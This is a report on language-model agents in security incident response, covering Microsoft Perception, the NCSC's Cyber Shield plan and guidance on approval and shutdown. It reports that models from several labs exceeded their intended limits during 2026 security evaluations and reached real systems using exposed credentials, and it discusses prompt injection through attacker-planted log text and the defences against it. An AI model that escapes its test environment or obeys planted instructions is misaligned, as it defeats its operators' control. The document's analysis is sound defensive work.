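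Requiring two sources to agree before blocking means waiting for the slower one, and the product won't block attacks that only one detects. If each source detects 90% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both detect only 81%. Machines that can't run an agent may never meet the requirement. Account lockout has a similar trade-off. A system can slow password attempts from an unfamiliar place instead of locking the account for everyone, but an attacker who guesses from many places then gets more attempts.

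To protect language-model agents, Pasquini and colleagues replaced text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent read the logs. None of their attacks then succeeded, and the agents still did their normal work. The defender has to identify in advance every place where such text can appear, and attackers can still use any place the defender misses. The method may remove more useful information in security work than in fault repair, because the text an attacker sends is often the main evidence of the attack.

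Screening keeps the text but first uses a model to check it for planted instructions. In tests by Koutidis and colleagues, screening raised the share of 200 hostile inputs caught from 25% to 94.5%, and it wrongly stopped one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Putting a smaller model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile inputs. Fourteen seconds is too slow for approving each sign-in as it happens, but it would matter much less for isolating a workstation, a decision that took Microsoft Defender 102 seconds at QNET.

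## Language-model agents as responders

Most of the products described so far choose from a short list of prepared actions. A language-model agent also decides what evidence to collect and in what order to act. The software around the model gives it an instruction, the alert and descriptions of the tools it may use, such as a search of sign-in records or a command that disables an account. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, and the software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step, and the process repeats until the model reports a conclusion or the software stops it.

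An agent's tools determine what it can do. An agent with only search tools can recommend a block but can't impose one. If it also has a command that isolates machines, it can contain an intruder itself. If it can run any script on a server, nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. A responder can use a language model without giving it this much freedom, as Koutidis and colleagues showed with their fixed list.

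The extra freedom helps when an intruder has done several things. Disabling a stolen mail account may leave in place an inbox rule that forwards the victim's messages. An agent can look for such rules, delete them and check whether the intruder has used other accounts. But an agent's behaviour is harder to test than a fixed rule's. It may investigate the same alert differently on two occasions, so one successful trial is weaker evidence that it works. Think Digital Partners' *When AI goes off script* (2025) argues that agents combine the unpredictability of human decisions with the speed and scale of machines.

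Errors can also accumulate. If an investigation takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

A language-model agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or it may build on the mistake. For example, it may attribute a sign-in to the wrong employee and then investigate that person's laptop.

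### One incident from alert to containment

Some devices without a keyboard, such as meeting-room screens, let users sign in by showing a short code that they type into the real login page on another device. In device-code phishing, an attacker requests such a code and persuades an employee to enter it, which signs the attacker's device in as the employee.

The incident below is invented, but its stages follow Microsoft's description of Perception, its system of security agents.

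| Stage | What happens | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Defender flags a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, which automatically starts the triage agent | Staff chose this trigger beforehand |
| Triage | The agent reads the alert and the email that carried the code, and judges the attack real | An analyst can review the verdict and the reasons |
| Investigation | Another agent finds two more stolen accounts, including one that had raised no alert | Nobody needs to approve a search |
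| Recommendation | The agent proposes containing all three accounts | An analyst approves, rejects or changes the proposal |
| Containment | Defender blocks the accounts | Staff can restore them later |
| Repair | An agent proposes blocking device codes for employees who don't need them | The owner of the sign-in system approves, because the change affects the whole company |

If the triage agent wrongly classifies the sign-in as harmless, nobody receives a request for approval. An analyst might still find the mistake when reviewing the verdict, but people in Bono's phishing experiment were more likely to miss an attack when an AI agent had labeled it harmless.

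Approving containment is also harder than approving a single block. The analyst sees a finished description of the attack and a list of three user accounts. If the agent misread a record early in the investigation, the analyst may have to repeat much of the work to discover that one of the accounts belongs to an innocent colleague. An agent can make the review easier by linking each conclusion to the original record and asking for separate approval to contain each account.

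### Microsoft Perception

Microsoft introduced Project Perception in July 2026 in *Rethinking security for the age of AI*. The system has red agents that look for ways to break in, blue agents that investigate threats, and green agents that repair weaknesses. Microsoft calls the system's connections to other products "actuators" because they turn an agent's decision into a change to an account, a device or a setting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, Google had released a similar platform in May, also with red, blue and green agents.

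Parts of Microsoft's Perception platform left preview in November 2026. In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) lists four blue agents and a Recon Agent as generally available, but no green agent, and reports that integrations and "vulnerability shielding" remain in preview.

Microsoft (2026) says its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Its Attack Investigation Agent then examines the confirmed threats by searching devices, accounts, email and cloud systems, including activity that raised no alert, and reconstructs the order of events. It can recommend containing an account or isolating a device. Customers can set both agents to start automatically, so several investigations may be under way before an analyst opens the first alert.

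It is less clear how far the system can act on its own findings. On its product page, Microsoft says that actuators let agents contain threats and that green agents "remediate and harden". In the FAQ on the same page, it says only that green agents recommend actions. Microsoft also promises human approval for "high-impact" actions but doesn't list them. A customer would need to know whether isolating one laptop counts as high-impact, because that determines whether the agent can do it at 3 a.m. without waiting for someone to approve it.

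Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, observed at launch that the system's value lies in autonomous action, which is where Microsoft keeps a person involved. At companies that use both products, Defender's older attack disruption can disable an account without human approval, while the newer agents recommend the same action and wait for approval, even though they can examine much more evidence. This may be partly because Microsoft has measured the precision of each attack disruption detector on customers' data, and an agent that plans a new investigation each time is harder to validate this way.

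Other controls apply to every action. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, and a session records its activity, recommendations and approvals, according to United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026). Users can reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. These controls existed when the preview opened in August, but were unproven in large organisations, according to the article. Its advice to customers was to test approvals during realistic incidents and find out how to reverse a wrong action.

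Customers pay for Perception by usage and can set a budget. An attacker who sets off thousands of alerts could therefore make the agents expensive to run. If the agents stop when the budget runs out, the attacker could exhaust it before starting the real attack. Microsoft doesn't explain on its product page what happens at the limit, so customers would need to ask before relying on the agents at night.

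### What the performance figures measure

Microsoft's best-known result for this technology is a score of 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. A high score shows that a system can reproduce flaws and understand how to exploit them, but United Nations University points out that it doesn't show that the system can avoid false positives or safely repair a working network. The score also comes from MDASH, a separate group of agents that manages software vulnerabilities. In July, Microsoft still described using the same specialised model in other security work as a next step.

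The 80% figure for triage is the share of alerts on which the agent can reach a verdict, right or wrong. At that rate, an agent handling the 4,484 alerts a day in the study that Mohsin and colleagues cited would judge about 3,600 and leave about 900 for people to sort. If 99% of its verdicts were correct, it would still make about 36 mistakes a day, and the harm would depend on how many were missed attacks.

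Early customers used Project Perception mainly to investigate incidents. Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026) describes this work during the limited preview. Karsten Bode, a security architect at TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, told Microsoft that the Triage Agent gives analysts a helpful basis for faster decisions. His statement includes no count of correct or mistaken containment decisions.

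The small live test by Koutidis and colleagues came closer to measuring such decisions because it compared proposed blocks with known attacks. Its results can't be applied to Perception, because Perception uses different models and can gather more evidence.

A useful trial must count needless containment separately from missed attacks. Suppose two agents each handle 100 incidents, 60 real attacks and 40 harmless events. The costs per mistake are those used earlier for an office laptop and a payment server at night.

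| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 57 | 48 |
| Attacks missed | 3 | 12 |
| Harmless activity blocked | 8 | 1 |
| Harmless activity left alone | 32 | 39 |
| Share of decisions that were right | 89% | 87% |
| Cost of mistakes if all incidents are on laptops | $61,600 | $240,200 |
| Cost of mistakes if all are on payment servers | $4.6 million | $2.9 million |

The two agents are almost equally accurate, but a company should prefer A for its laptops and B for its payment servers. A trial should also record how long each decision took and give a human team the same incidents and tools. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent is faster because it reasons faster or because it started while the alert was still waiting in the analysts' queue.

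### Cyber Shield, a plan for national defence

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to use agents on a much larger scale. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a national defence system in a lecture on 27 May 2026, and the NCSC published its plan for Cyber Shield on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of agents in which a red agent looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems while a blue agent defends those systems in real time. The agents would work across critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own it. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages them finding weaknesses and defending against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Both descriptions can be true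 if owners set limits in advance and the agents act freely within them.

The plan has six core functions, and they are at very different stages. The table compares them with Perception.

| System | Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sort alerts, investigate attacks and recommend containment | Generally available |
| Perception | Vulnerability shielding | Preview |
| Cyber Shield | Scan British networks automatically | Exists in some form |
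| Cyber Shield | Block known malicious domains and networks automatically across the country | Part of the plan |
| Cyber Shield | Defend infrastructure with paired red and blue agents | Part of the plan |
| Cyber Shield | Repair vulnerabilities without any human involvement | Does not exist yet |

The NCSC says some functions need significant research first. It plans to test them with defenders in government and critical sectors before turning to commercial versions, but it gave no timeline. In May, The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) had reported hopes that the system would be running within five years. The agency's annual review, in *Cyber Shield* (2026), describes a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response, so it offers no results yet.

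Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* lists automatic blocking of malicious domains among the shield's functions. Of these functions, it is the closest to ordinary automated response, and it doesn't need a language model once somebody has compiled the list. But an error does more harm at national scale. A company that blocks its payment provider by mistake harms itself and its customers, whereas a wrong entry on a national list could within minutes cut off every organisation that uses the list, as faulty vendor updates have done. The NCSC could release new entries in stages, as vendors now do with updates.

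### The argument from speed

Those who want agents to act alone argue mainly that attacks now move faster than people can approve a response. Microsoft compares two similar phishing campaigns. The earlier one used a kit called EvilTokens and took about 14 days. The more recent one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Waiting 15 minutes for approval would have taken up less than 0.1% of the first campaign but almost 18% of the second.

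Growth from 10 to 3,000 is about 8.2 doublings. If it was steady, the number of targets doubled roughly every

85 / 8.2 ≈ 10.3 minutes

The table shows the effect of different waits at that rate. It assumes the first alert comes when the attacker has targeted 10 people, and the durations are invented.

| Response | Time to containment | Users targeted by then |
|---|---|---|
| The alert waits 30 minutes, an analyst investigates for 40, and a manager approves in 5 | 75 minutes | About 1,500 |
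| An agent investigates for 3 minutes, and a manager approves in 5 | 8 minutes | 17 |
| An agent investigates for 3 minutes and acts alone | 3 minutes | 12 |
| An agent investigates for 3 minutes, and nobody approves for 5 hours | Just over 5 hours | All 3,000 |

During working hours, most of the improvement comes from faster investigation, and removing the approval step as well saves only five more targets. At night, removing that step allows the response to stop a campaign that would otherwise have ended before the response began. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for removing approval at an organisation with nobody on call than at one with a staffed SOC.

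The calculation may overstate how effective containment is. Microsoft, which sells the containment product and chose the example, doesn't say how the campaign grew, and an attacker can email thousands of people at once. Containing one stolen account also doesn't stop messages sent from the attacker's own servers, and a targeted user may not become a victim.

Fast attacks also predate language-model agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread between computers and networks without an operator. It reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, but a kill switch kept it from encrypting more than perhaps a couple of hundred thousand. The malware Emotet searched victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied to them automatically.

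WannaCry used the same flaw on every machine, so a fixed rule could block that route everywhere. An attacking agent might try another way in after a block, and a defender may then need to interpret a sequence of actions that no existing rule covers. This is a better reason to use language models in defence than speed alone. Existing products can already isolate a laptop quickly, and attack disruption took about two minutes at QNET.

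Organisations can also relieve some of the time pressure by fixing known weaknesses before an attack. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) warns about frameworks that use agents to attack, and its title suggests that the methods are mostly old. Perception can help with the slower work of fixing weaknesses too. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) shows how it turns an article about a threat that "attacks at machine speed" into checks for exposure, new detections and a ranked list of fixes, all of which a company can review before an attack.

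By September 2026, there was still limited evidence of a general surge in attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that AI could transform attack and defence within months. Defenders can prepare for that change without assuming that every attack already takes 85 minutes.

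### Why defenders can't use agents as attackers do

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, set out the case for caution in September. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems, while defenders face only political ones. An attacker might need to find out, for example, whether an exploit exists for a particular flaw. A defender may know exactly how to close the flaw but still need another department to accept the downtime.

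According to Martin, Chismon argues that automated systems handle clear signals of success well, and that an attacker's agent gets such a signal when an exploit works or malware contacts its control server. A defender's agent often doesn't. If it disables an account and nothing else happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

Mistakes also tend to harm attackers less than defenders, so an attacker can use a much less reliable agent. A failed attack often has little consequence for the attacker, but a defender acts on systems that the organisation needs. Suppose each side's agent makes 1,000 attempts. An attacker who succeeds only 1% of the time gets in ten times. A defender whose actions are correct 99% of the time causes ten wrongful interruptions, and one of them could take down remote access for the whole company.

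Because success is hard to measure and mistakes are expensive, Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a botched defence and one caused by an attack, except that they could reprimand only the defender.

The lack of a success signal is a bigger problem for some defensive tasks than for others. After a green agent repairs a flaw, a red agent can try the original exploit again, and if it fails, that is good evidence that the repair worked. Paired agents, as in the NCSC's Cyber Shield plan, could provide this signal repeatedly. Showing that the repair left every business function intact is harder, because an agent would need tests of the payment page, the staff login and everything else the company depends on. Organisations often lack such tests because nobody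 has a complete list of the dependencies.

Requiring a person to weigh every action goes further than existing practice. Firewalls and attack disruption already block activity automatically, and someone can be responsible for their settings without approving each block. This works best when the actions are predictable. It is harder to be responsible for an agent that may combine its tools in a way nobody had considered.

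Chismon's post does leave room for automation. It gives defenders five criteria for judging how risky automation would be. One way to apply them is to compare two actions an agent might propose:

| Criterion | Isolate an office laptop | Change a firewall rule for the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Everyone whose traffic crosses the firewall |
| Impact | A few hours of lost work | Possibly the loss of a business function |
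| Criticality | Usually low | High if payments or remote access depend on the traffic |
| Predictability | Staff know what isolation does | Undocumented connections may fail |
| Reversibility | Staff can release it from a console | Staff can delete the rule if they can still reach the firewall |

The criteria cover only the danger of acting, so a company also has to consider the danger of waiting, as in the earlier cost rule. But the criteria don't require the cost rule's probabilities and dollar amounts, so they are easier to use when a company first decides what to delegate.

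The NCSC considers agents promising enough to build a national programme around, but too immature to rely on today. This fits its earlier work with the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* names automated response as one of three promising uses, alongside hardening systems and improving detection and investigation. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. He calls safe autonomous action an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it. Meanwhile, he warns that organisations "cannot risk just waiting" for agents to protect them and should keep improving their security by traditional means.

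### Approval, supervision and shutdown

Governments have given similar advice about agents in general. The NCSC says organisations should decide before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If they can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, they shouldn't deploy it. The NCSC also wants companies to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency, according to Information Security Buzz.

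Joint guidance from several countries takes the same approach. The US National Security Agency summarises the advice as deploying agents incrementally, with rigorous monitoring, explicit accountability and human oversight. Agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK endorsed the guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version adds that risks can come from an agent's components and connections to other systems as well as from its own behaviour. In separate guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says that relying heavily on manual work makes threats harder to investigate, and that AI can support faster response "when used safely, securely and responsibly".

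The NCSC says never to grant an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. This advice is hard to apply to security agents because investigating a stolen account may require reading private email, and containing an intruder requires the ability to interrupt important machines. A company can give the investigating agent broad permission to read but no permission to change anything. A separate agent, or ordinary software, can carry out approved actions with an identity that works only on certain machines. An intruder who misleads the investigating agent must then still get a harmful proposal past the limits on the system that carries out actions.

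Vendors' replies mostly support the guidance. Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security company Averlon told Information Security Buzz that network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions. Network access matters for responders because they read text that attackers may have planted, and an agent with unrestricted internet access could send evidence to an outsider. Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* argues that most of the recommended controls are familiar and that the difficulty is in applying them to a new kind of system. Darktrace sells security for such systems, so it benefits from that view, but the problem is real, because predicting when an agent will use a permission to disable accounts is much harder than writing the permission down.

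The NCSC's interim advice starts with how much autonomy, if any, an agent needs. DIGIT explains that some agents only make suggestions, while others can change live systems with little or no human involvement, and that the possible damage grows with that freedom. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta went beyond their intended limits during security evaluations in the summer of 2026 and reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show why a written instruction to stay within a test environment can't replace a technical barrier, although the models had offensive tasks, so the incidents don't show how often a defensive agent would exceed its instructions.

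The advice also calls for a way to shut agents down in an emergency, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. Scott Walker, chief architect at Orange Cyberdefense, responded that companies should put security first and keep people in control.

Shutting down a security agent prevents further actions but doesn't necessarily undo those it has taken. If it has isolated 20 servers, they may remain offline. If it was halfway through containing an intruder, the intruder may still be able to use some stolen accounts. Staff need a list of completed and unfinished actions, and a way to reverse each one without the agent's help.

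The shutdown control must also keep working when the agent has made a serious mistake. An agent that disables administrators' accounts could lock out the people meant to stop it, much as Cloudflare's outage kept customers out of the control panel they needed. A company can keep the control on a separate system with its own login, but it must protect that login, because an intruder who obtains it can turn off the defence.
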